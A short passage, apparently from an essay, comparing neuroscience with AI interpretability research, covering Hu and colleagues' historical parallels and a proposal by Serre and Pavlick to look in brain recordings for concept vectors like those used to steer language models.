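AI researchers could also have worked out most of Hu's advice for themselves. Four of the five questions come with examples of AI researchers making mistakes and then finding them, though neuroscientists had usually made the same mistakes earlier. Hu and colleagues observe that research on image classifiers followed "a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience despite the precedents, which suggests that reading more neuroscience could have saved some time.

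Hu and colleagues knew how both histories had turned out when they chose their examples, so their comparison doesn't show that anyone in 2012 could have used neuroscience to predict what AI researchers would find. One of the more definite predictions is about the brain and comes from AI research. Adding a certain vector to a language model's activations makes it respond to "good" with its opposite, "bad", and adding another makes it answer in Spanish. Serre and Pavlick argue that if human concepts are organised similarly, neuroscientists should be able to recover such relationships from brain recordings by addition and subtraction.
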